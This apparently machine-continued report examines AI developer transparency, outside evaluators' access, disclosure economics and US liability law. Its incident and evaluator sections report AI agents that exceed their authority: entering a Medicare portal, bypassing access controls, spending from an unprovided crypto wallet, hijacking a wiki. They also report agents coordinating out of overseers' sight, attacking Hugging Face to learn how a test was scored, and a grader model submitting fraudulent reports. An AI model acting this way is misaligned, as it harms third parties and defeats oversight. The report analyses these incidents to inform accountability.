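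OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. To find out how many, OpenAI could withhold the reminder from a random sample of conversations and compare the two groups. If 48% of chats stopped within five minutes with the reminder and 45% did without it, OpenAI's figure would be accurate even though the reminder had almost no effect.

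The article's figures do not include how often alerts reached parents, which OpenAI and Common Sense Media were arguing about that same day.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave companies an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed especially little about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects the models have.

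The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed, because the index also changed its indicators and added companies. The gap between 95 and 14 is more informative, since it shows that a developer can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. However, IBM, which scored 95, sells mainly to other businesses, so it has much less to reveal about people in crisis. The index also gives companies credit for publishing a figure even if the figure is wrong.

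Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies' work increasingly concerned the stages before release, such as training models to behave well and testing them. Keyword searches suggested that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed products, including persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial uses.

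Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to neglect such research or keep it quiet. But the share was only 6% for universities, which don't have commercial chatbots to protect. Academics may have avoided these topics because they lacked the data, as Strauss and colleagues would expect, or because research on training and testing was easier and more fashionable. The 4% figure alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to show whether companies skipped the research or did it and kept it private, as some people have claimed OpenAI did with its economic findings.

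The count also ends before OpenAI published its distress figures and before both 2025 usage studies. It excludes system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of new models. A count through 2026 might be more favorable to the companies.

### Incident reports

OpenAI now publishes reports when its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, do things that nobody authorized. Outsiders helped bring this about. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who had reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history of a German wiki for software developers, reported finding roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over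 a wiki* (2026). Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

On September 16, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A chatbot that encouraged a user's delusion would not obviously fit any of these categories.

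By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment, reasoning that it could because it had found the information in public. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on what it had found.

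OpenAI deserves credit for the detail in these reports. In the hospital case, the agent's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether its actions were ethical, but it went ahead, and an automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Other developers can use these details, unlike a bare count of incidents, to check whether their own graders reward the same behavior.

The list is much less useful for judging how often agents misbehave. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, which could mean that agents behaved worse then or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. OpenAI disclosed four June cases in mid-October, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation traffic, which should uncover more incidents. It has also cut models off from the live internet during training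 and evaluation, which should prevent some. If the list grows more slowly next year, readers won't know why unless OpenAI also publishes how much agent activity it monitored.

The list also doesn't show how many organizations were affected. According to another Geo News headline, OpenAI alerted more than 100 groups to rogue agent activity. This doesn't contradict the count of 19 incidents, since one incident can involve many organizations.

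The Medicare breach shows that those affected by an incident can wait months to hear of it. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs entered a restricted part of a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long.

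Some of those 84 days may have passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. Better monitoring would shorten that delay, while a deadline for notifying victims would shorten only the time between discovery and notification. An incident report should therefore give the dates when the incident happened, when the company found it and when it told those affected. The public also waited on the government, which confirmed the breach on September 24. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

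Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Australian government also disagreed about what the model did. OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining at the time. Both said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The government could check OpenAI's account against its own server. A family that wants to know why ChatGPT's safeguards failed has at best the chat, and none of the company's records of how its software handled the conversation.

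Outsiders could estimate how complete a company's list is by searching for incidents independently. If they found ten and the company had already published four of them, the list would cover roughly 40% of the incidents that outsiders can find. It might cover more or less of those that leave no public trace. In the wiki episode, outsiders found an incident that OpenAI had not already published. One case is too few to estimate a percentage, but it shows that before September 2026, the lack of a disclosure from OpenAI was not good evidence that no incident had occurred.

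OpenAI has published a list of 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. The list is not evidence that its agents misbehave more often than its rivals' agents, but customers and journalists may well read it that way. A developer that publishes nothing may therefore look safer than OpenAI, which gives rivals a reason not to publish similar lists.

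## Studies and inspections done with company access

Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, a university team has studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI, and social scientists have run experiments with Facebook's cooperation. These projects are the most direct test of whether excluding researchers matters, because they show what researchers learned only because they had access.

### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

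Charnock and colleagues report that METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026, and that Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. They report that METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An outsider without access would almost certainly have missed it.

It is less clear that the job needed an outsider. An Anthropic employee assigned to attack the same system for three weeks might have found the same problems, but the public would probably have heard less about them.

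The second case began during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could study what the agents had done to its servers, but only OpenAI had the records of the agents' reasoning. Three outsiders were able to read those records during the six-day investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what the evaluators received: about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The evaluators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored,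 an aim nobody could have learned of from Hugging Face's servers alone.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. A reader would need answers to all three to judge how likely this is to happen again.

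The evaluators could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the evaluators from testing their explanations on it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence, along with freedom to choose methods and publish results.

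### Checking data that the company selected

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the evaluators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could easily miss an agent that read the messages and declined to take part. After METR noted the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set. On that visit, the evaluators learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. One agent with that name had organized much of the work.

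The evaluators also checked whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They could do this because the message board and the transcripts recorded the same events, and the check persuaded them that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

Evaluators could use a similar check to study harm to users. Suppose a company gave them every conversation that its software had flagged as possibly delusional. People who had already donated their chat logs to researchers could let the evaluators search that set for their conversations. If 100 donors had delusional conversations and only 60 of those donors appeared in the set, the software would be missing 40% of cases like theirs. The percentage might differ for other users, because donors are unusual, but the company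 could no longer claim that the set was complete.

Without a second record to check against, evaluators largely have to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which they don't think is feasible yet.

METR also has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It deserves credit for admitting this. OpenAI's feedback on the draft also led to changes in emphasis. Together, these influences suggest that readers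 should trust the report's facts more than its tone.

### Terms for longer assessments

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, September 12, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to hosting evaluators permanently. He promised them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

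By mid-October a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's team will stay for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

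NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but agrees that they don't amount to employee-level access, because OpenAI decides what each assessment needs. The terms are better than in the summer in one respect, which is that METR will be able to sample records from a training run and set its own priorities within it. OpenAI chose the run, but probably not to make itself look good, since it is the company's largest of its type.

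The agreements also determine what can be published. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. Amodei has proposed a narrower rule. Under it, a developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains a similar limit and allows Apollo to tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

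Even the narrower rule leaves a lot open to dispute. For example, a company could describe the share of its users in crisis as commercially sensitive, though the figure would also be unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. Readers would then at least know if something important was missing.

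Apollo's agreement is stricter about conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from having employees' careless remarks quoted against it in a lawsuit. It could also keep an employee's warning out of the report if no document supports it, and hearing such warnings is one of the main reasons to have evaluators work on site.

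Evaluators' written records create legal risk for developers because courts can order their disclosure. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They worry that companies that agree to voluntary assessments will take on this risk while those that refuse avoid it. They suggest that evaluators warn the developer when someone demands the evaluators' records, and ask courts to keep sensitive material confidential. But they say developers will have to accept much of the risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

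Charnock and colleagues discuss the option of an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. Such a clause could make the published record very misleading. If four of ten assessments found serious problems and the developers blocked three of those four, only one of the seven published reports would describe serious problems. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings.

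Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense when alerts to parents aren't working, because parents would stop relying on the alerts if they knew.

There is no agreement on who should pay for these evaluations. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in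 those businesses trusting the technology.

OpenAI's four pilots concern training, internal use and the company's tests for behavior such as deception, and none is about users' mental health. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the focus on stages before release by noting that the Hugging Face incident arose well before release, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. That is a good reason to examine training, but harm to users mostly happens after release. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and self-harm in the audits they propose, and an evaluator embedded at OpenAI would be well placed to study both.

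### The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of users' well-being done with OpenAI's cooperation. The MIT team also published a longer account of the experiment. OpenAI's staff used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

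The MIT team ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 people in nine groups of about 109. Each group was assigned one way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used ChatGPT heavily. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

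The trial's best-remembered finding is that participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the results are a poor guide to how chatbots affect someone who talks to one for hours.

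The outside researchers, from MIT, led the trial, which was the part of the project that depended least on company data. They could have done much of it without OpenAI by paying for accounts and asking participants to share their chats, but only OpenAI could have searched three million ordinary conversations.

In a joint study, OpenAI could encourage a random sample of heavy ChatGPT users to take more breaks, and outside researchers could survey them and a comparison group for several months. If the encouraged users used ChatGPT less and became less lonely, that would be much stronger evidence of harm than the correlation. If they used it less but were just as lonely, heavy use would look more like a symptom of loneliness.

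### What happened when Facebook shared data

Social media researchers have more experience working with company data. In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One, through which academics could apply to study Facebook data. Facebook took until 2020 to release the main dataset, which covered links people shared on the platform, with random noise added to protect privacy.

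In 2021 Facebook admitted that the American data left out about half of its users because it included only people whose activity revealed their political leanings. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published separately. The error was serious because the missing half presumably cared less about politics. If the included half saw ten political links a week and the rest saw two, for example, the true average would be six, but a researcher using the data would report ten.

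The omission appears to have been a mistake, but such mistakes can damage research as badly as deliberate omissions. Researchers could have analyzed the dataset correctly and still reached wrong conclusions about Americans as a whole. Giglietto caught the problem because Facebook had also published other figures.

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, let academics run experiments on its platforms around the 2020 US election. With users' consent, the researchers changed what thousands of people saw for about three months, which no outsider could have done on that scale without Meta's cooperation. Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarization.

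The project had stronger protections than most. The lead academics had the final say over the text of the papers, Meta could not veto results it disliked, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. But Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission." The academics didn't know enough about Meta's systems to think of every question they should have asked.

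In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had changed its ordinary algorithm during the experiment, as part of emergency measures around the election, so the comparison group saw less misinformation than usual. The results may accurately describe the algorithm of late 2020, but they are weaker evidence about the one people used before and after. Meta had publicly announced some of the measures, but readers of the original paper could still easily have taken the comparison group's feed as typical.

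AI researchers should expect the same difficulty, because developers change their chatbots often. A study that compares ChatGPT users in March and June could be measuring the effect of a model update, a new safety filter or a change in the flagging software. Researchers should ask developers for a dated list of such changes before they ask for more conversations. The list would take little work to provide and would reveal little about how the changes worked.

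### Grants without data

Companies also fund outside research without opening their records. In December 2025 OpenAI announced up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, by the academics Matias and Epps (2025), calls this "grantwashing," meaning giving a little money to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the necessary data.

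Matias and Epps point out that the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum grant. OpenAI's whole program would pay for about three such projects. They argue that underfunded studies produce inconclusive results, which let a company claim that the science is uncertain. They also compare the program with Meta's $50,000 grants to six scientists in 2019, which Meta made while its leaders were pressing internal researchers to limit the company's liability.

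There is still a good case for small company grants. OpenAI helped fund the Stanford-led study of 19 people's donated chat logs, and this evidently didn't prevent unflattering results. A grant of $100,000 could pay for similar studies, or for interviews with people who have recovered from delusions. Researchers who refuse company money may wait a long time for a public grant, and the chatbots they want to study may no longer be available by then.

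The same grant would not pay for a credible estimate of how common severe harm is. A survey would need roughly 143,000 ChatGPT users, and the grant comes to only 70 cents for each. OpenAI could answer part of the question from its logs for far less than a survey would cost, so the criticism that it withholds data is stronger than the criticism that its grants are too small.

Company funding has another drawback, even when it produces good results. Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame technology companies refuse to talk to scientists those companies fund. If most specialists in chatbots and mental health took OpenAI's grants, those families might have few specialists they were willing to talk to, and courts might have trouble finding an expert witness whom both sides trusted. Matias and Epps would like AI companies to give 3% to 5% of their research budgets to independent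 safety science. That would pay for larger studies, but it could increase distrust unless someone other than the companies distributed the money.

In 2026, OpenAI also offered grants for research on teenagers. Their value will depend heavily on whether the researchers get records as well as money. OpenAI already offers economists both. Mental health records are more sensitive, but researchers might not need to read them. OpenAI could run each grant holder's questions over its logs and return only totals, much as Anthropic did in its 2026 pilot.

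## Why silence can pay: models of disclosure and the rules of liability

Most buyers are suspicious of a seller who won't answer a question. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone would force companies to disclose everything they know about their products. AI developers disclose far less than that, so at least one of those conditions must not hold. US liability law also gives companies reasons to withhold findings and, in some cases, to avoid looking for them.

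### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a box of apples. The box holds up to 100, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

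The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose ten companies sell chatbots that seriously harm between 1 and 10 users in every 10,000, with a different whole number at each company. If all ten stay silent, users assume that each has the average rate, 5.5. The companies with rates of 1 to 5 then gain by publishing. This raises the average among the silent companies to 8, so those with rates of 6 and 7 publish too. The average of the remaining three is 9, so the company with a rate of 8 publishes, followed by the one with a rate of 9. Users can then infer that the last company's rate is 10, even if it stays silent.

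Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. A seller can always reveal everything, so a seller will be vague only if buyers then rate the product at least as highly as it deserves. This means no product is underrated. Buyers who reason correctly don't overrate products on average, so with no underrated products to offset them, there can't be overrated ones either. Every seller in effect reveals the truth. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism."

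The argument assumes that companies know their rates, that users know companies have this information, that publishing it costs nothing, and that users can check what companies publish and draw the right conclusion when a company stays silent. None of these assumptions fully holds for chatbots.

### Where the argument fails

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers theories of why managers withhold information. In one of them, a silent manager may have no information to disclose. Suppose there are now twenty chatbot companies. Ten have measured their rates, which again run from 1 to 10. The other ten have the same spread of rates but have never measured them. Users can't tell a company that is hiding a bad rate from one that doesn't know its rate.

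The companies that measured rates of 1 to 6 will publish them, and those that measured rates of 7 to 10 will stay silent. The silent group then has fourteen members, including the ten companies that never measured their rates, and users assume each has the group's average rate of about 6.4. This helps a company that knows its rate is 10, but it hurts the ten that never measured, whose true average is 5.5.

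Readers of OpenAI's distress figures are in a similar position, because they can't tell whether the company also calculated rates for earlier months. A regulator could help by making companies list the studies they have run, even without the results. Once users know that a company has measured something, they have reason to be suspicious again if it doesn't publish the results.

Users also have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. The informed players shared good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately, and how much they withheld depended on what they expected the others to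 do.

Chatbot users get very little feedback of this kind. Unlike a buyer who can open a box of apples, someone who chooses a chatbot never learns its rate of harm. The players in the experiment at least knew that the other person had information, while many chatbot users have probably never wondered what the developer knows.

Another difficulty is that outsiders can't check the rates that AI developers publish. In Grossman's model, a claim that the seller won't guarantee counts as saying nothing. A strict skeptic would therefore give developers little credit for their published rates, and a developer with a truly low rate would gain little by publishing it. Independent checks would be worth money to such a developer because they would let it prove that it was safer than its rivals.

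When quality is too hard to describe or check, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product. A mental health crisis also depends on the user, so a developer that promised to compensate every user who had one would pay for many crises it did not cause.

Companies can also choose which figures to publish. Milgrom shows that when buyers can take in only a few facts, a seller will report the most favorable ones. Sensible buyers then assume that anything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. If a developer tracked 50 measures of teenagers' safety and published five, parents should assume that the other 45 looked no better than the worst of the five. But parents can do this only if they know the other 45 exist.

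### When a duty to disclose discourages research

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a law requiring companies to publish what they find can leave everyone knowing less, because companies may run fewer studies.

In their model, a company can pay for a study that reveals how much harm its product causes, and customers buy less when they expect more harm. Suppose a company would earn $10 million if customers knew the product was safe and $2 million if they knew it was dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Under a duty to disclose, a company without a study earns, say, $5 million, because customers believe it doesn't know. Running the study raises its expected profit to $6 million, so the study is worth $1 million.

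If disclosure is voluntary, silence looks a little suspicious, and a silent company earns perhaps $4.5 million. A company that runs the study has an even chance of a good result, which earns it $10 million, or a bad one, which it withholds, earning $4.5 million. The average is $7.25 million, so the study is now worth $2.75 million. If the study costs $2 million, the company will run it only if it can withhold a bad result.

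In symbols, let *π(h)* be the company's profit when customers believe that the harm is *h*, and let *s* be the harm they assume when the company is silent. Then:

value of a study under a duty to disclose = average of *π(h)* − *π*(average *h*)

value of a study under voluntary disclosure = average of the larger of *π(h)* − *π(s)* and zero

Polinsky and Shavell prove that the second value is always higher. They also show that either system can be better for society, and they found no simple rule for when each one is. In their model, voluntary disclosure brings out more good news, but bad news stays hidden, which does little to help someone who wants to know whether chatbots cause delusions. However, the model leaves out the possibility that a company finds a danger and fixes it without telling anyone. Including that possibility would strengthen the case for voluntary disclosure.

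The government could require the studies as well as the results. If it could do this perfectly, Polinsky and Shavell would favor mandatory disclosure, but regulators don't know enough about each product to do so. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't require tests for heavier riders or of how long the brake cables last. A 2024 testing rule for chatbots could easily have covered suicide but missed delusions, as OpenAI's own standard tests did until late 2025.

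The result also depends on who pays for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. In the model, companies take exactly the care that courts require, so they never pay. Customers bear the harm, and a duty to disclose again discourages research. But the model covers only carelessness in making the product. Polinsky and Shavell set aside negligent failure to disclose a danger, which is a large part of what plaintiffs accuse AI developers of.

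Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so mandatory disclosure makes no difference in the basic model. But compensation for a suicide is never full, and many people who are harmed never sue.

If customers can take precautions, a strictly liable company may want to disclose even bad news so that they do. A developer that had to pay for every crisis its chatbot caused would have good reason to tell parents which patterns of use to watch for.

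### What US courts ask about knowledge

Most claims that chatbots have injured people fall under tort law, which lets the injured sue for compensation. Each US state has its own tort law. Courts have decided few cases about chatbots, so the main precedents concern other products.

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that warnings from experts and from AI companies themselves help show that misuse of a model was foreseeable. The same should hold for mental health harms. Now that OpenAI has published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, neither OpenAI nor a rival with a similar chatbot can easily argue that a suicidal user was unforeseeable. Publishing the figure therefore increased the legal risk for OpenAI, and probably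 for its competitors too.

Courts also treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If most developers test for emotional reliance, one that doesn't will look careless. But following common practice is not a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a court could fault a developer for not running an inexpensive search of its logs, even if no competitor had run one.

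Some claims can succeed without proof of carelessness, but usually only if the chatbot counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts had mostly treated software as a product only when it was part of a physical one. In May 2025, though, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI to go ahead.

A manufacturer must also warn users of dangers that it knew or should have known about. In California, the test for strict liability is whether the danger was known or knowable, given the best scientific knowledge available at the time. This standard works poorly when the company holds most of the data, because studying and sharing less of it reduces what is scientifically knowable.

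Courts have partly addressed this problem with a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they must test their products. But many courts don't let plaintiffs sue for failure to test alone. The plaintiff must also show that a test would have revealed the danger, and that a better design or warning would then have prevented the injury. This is hard to prove when nobody ran the test, so a company that never tested often faces less liability than one that knew of the danger.

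The difference grows when a jury can award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Many states allow them only if the plaintiff proves something like malice or conscious disregard of a known danger. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should usually be less than ten times compensation, and some states cap them. McMichael and Viscusi (2017) found in *The Punitive Damages Calculus* that caps reduce the size of awards but not how often courts make them.

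A company might also worry that fixing a product will look like an admission. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this risk. If a company makes a repair after someone is injured, the plaintiff can't use the repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was feasible when the company disputes this. The rule has gaps that matter for research:

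- It doesn't cover repairs made before the plaintiff's injury, so an update in October can be evidence for someone harmed in November.
- Many courts don't apply it to the investigation that led to the repair. A company may be able to keep a new safeguard out of a trial but not the report that recommended it.
- State rules differ. California's supreme court decided in 1974 that the state's version does not apply to strict liability.

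The last gap affects the Raine family, who are suing in a California state court. OpenAI announced its improvements to ChatGPT six months after Adam's death, and the family could try to use them as evidence on a strict liability claim.

Companies have asked courts for a privilege covering candid internal reviews of what went wrong, known as "self-critical analysis." A federal court recognized one in 1970 for a hospital's staff reviews, but the privilege has remained weak. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have other good incentives to conduct them, chiefly to avoid lawsuits. Congress and the states have given firmer protection to some error reports in aviation and medicine.

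Attorney-client privilege is much stronger, which gives companies a reason to involve lawyers in sensitive research. Judges have ruled on whether Meta could use the privilege to shield its lawyers' advice about internal studies.

### What one written warning can do

Suppose an engineer emails a manager before a launch to say that the chatbot starts agreeing with delusional users in long conversations. The company launches anyway, and a user is harmed. The plaintiff's lawyers can use the email to show that the company knew about the problem, when it found out, and that it had time to act. Otherwise, they would need experts to argue about what the company should have known. The email supports claims for both compensation and punitive damages.

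*The 6D effect*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design problem may later implicate the company. The post recommends that employees put warnings in writing because even one record that could be obtained in a lawsuit can make a company more careful. This could work for an individual warning, but if employees did it routinely, the company would have more reason to discourage the research that leads to warnings.

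The post cites a suit against 3M over "forever chemicals" as a case the company lost, but a federal appeals court ordered that suit dismissed in 2023. The Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end crash, is a better example. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the plaintiffs had evidence that Ford's managers had learned about the danger through crash tests and knew what the repairs would cost. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

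Later awards were larger. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old, Sergio Jimenez, was thrown from a minivan whose rear latch was allegedly defective. Chrysler had calculated that a better latch would cost $100,000 for new tooling and $0.50 per vehicle. A judge later reduced the General Motors award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the Chrysler award in 2001. Executives deciding whether to run a study may well remember the original verdicts better than the reductions.

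Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, argues that jurors in such cases wrongly compare $0.50 with the death of a child, when they should compare the cost of changing every vehicle with the number of deaths the change would prevent. He is right about the method, but the Chrysler case is a poor example. Fitting the better latch to a million minivans would have cost $600,000. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, recommends that companies value a life at roughly $9 million. By that standard, the better latch would have been worth fitting if it had even a 7% chance of saving one person. Chrysler's defense was that the latch it used did not significantly increase the risk, but if it did, the jurors' instinct was right.

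Viscusi also tested the idea on almost 500 people eligible for jury service, who considered a car accident case involving a company that had decided against a safety improvement. They were no less likely to award punitive damages when the company had done a sound cost-benefit analysis. They awarded more when the analysis had placed a higher value on a life, apparently because they used that number as a starting point.

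This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show what real juries do after hearing both sides and deliberating. A later experiment, reported by Viscusi in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards varied with how the company presented its analysis, so a good defense lawyer might be able to reduce them. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the original result unsurprising after the controversy over the Pinto. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that related research by Hastie and Viscusi failed to justify changing the system. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research, including a book that Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon, the defendant, had partly funded the research.

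There is less evidence that fear of such verdicts stops companies from studying risks. Viscusi blames the courts' hostility to risk analyses for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before its 2014 ignition-switch recall. That is plausible, but poor management could also have caused it.

### A worked example

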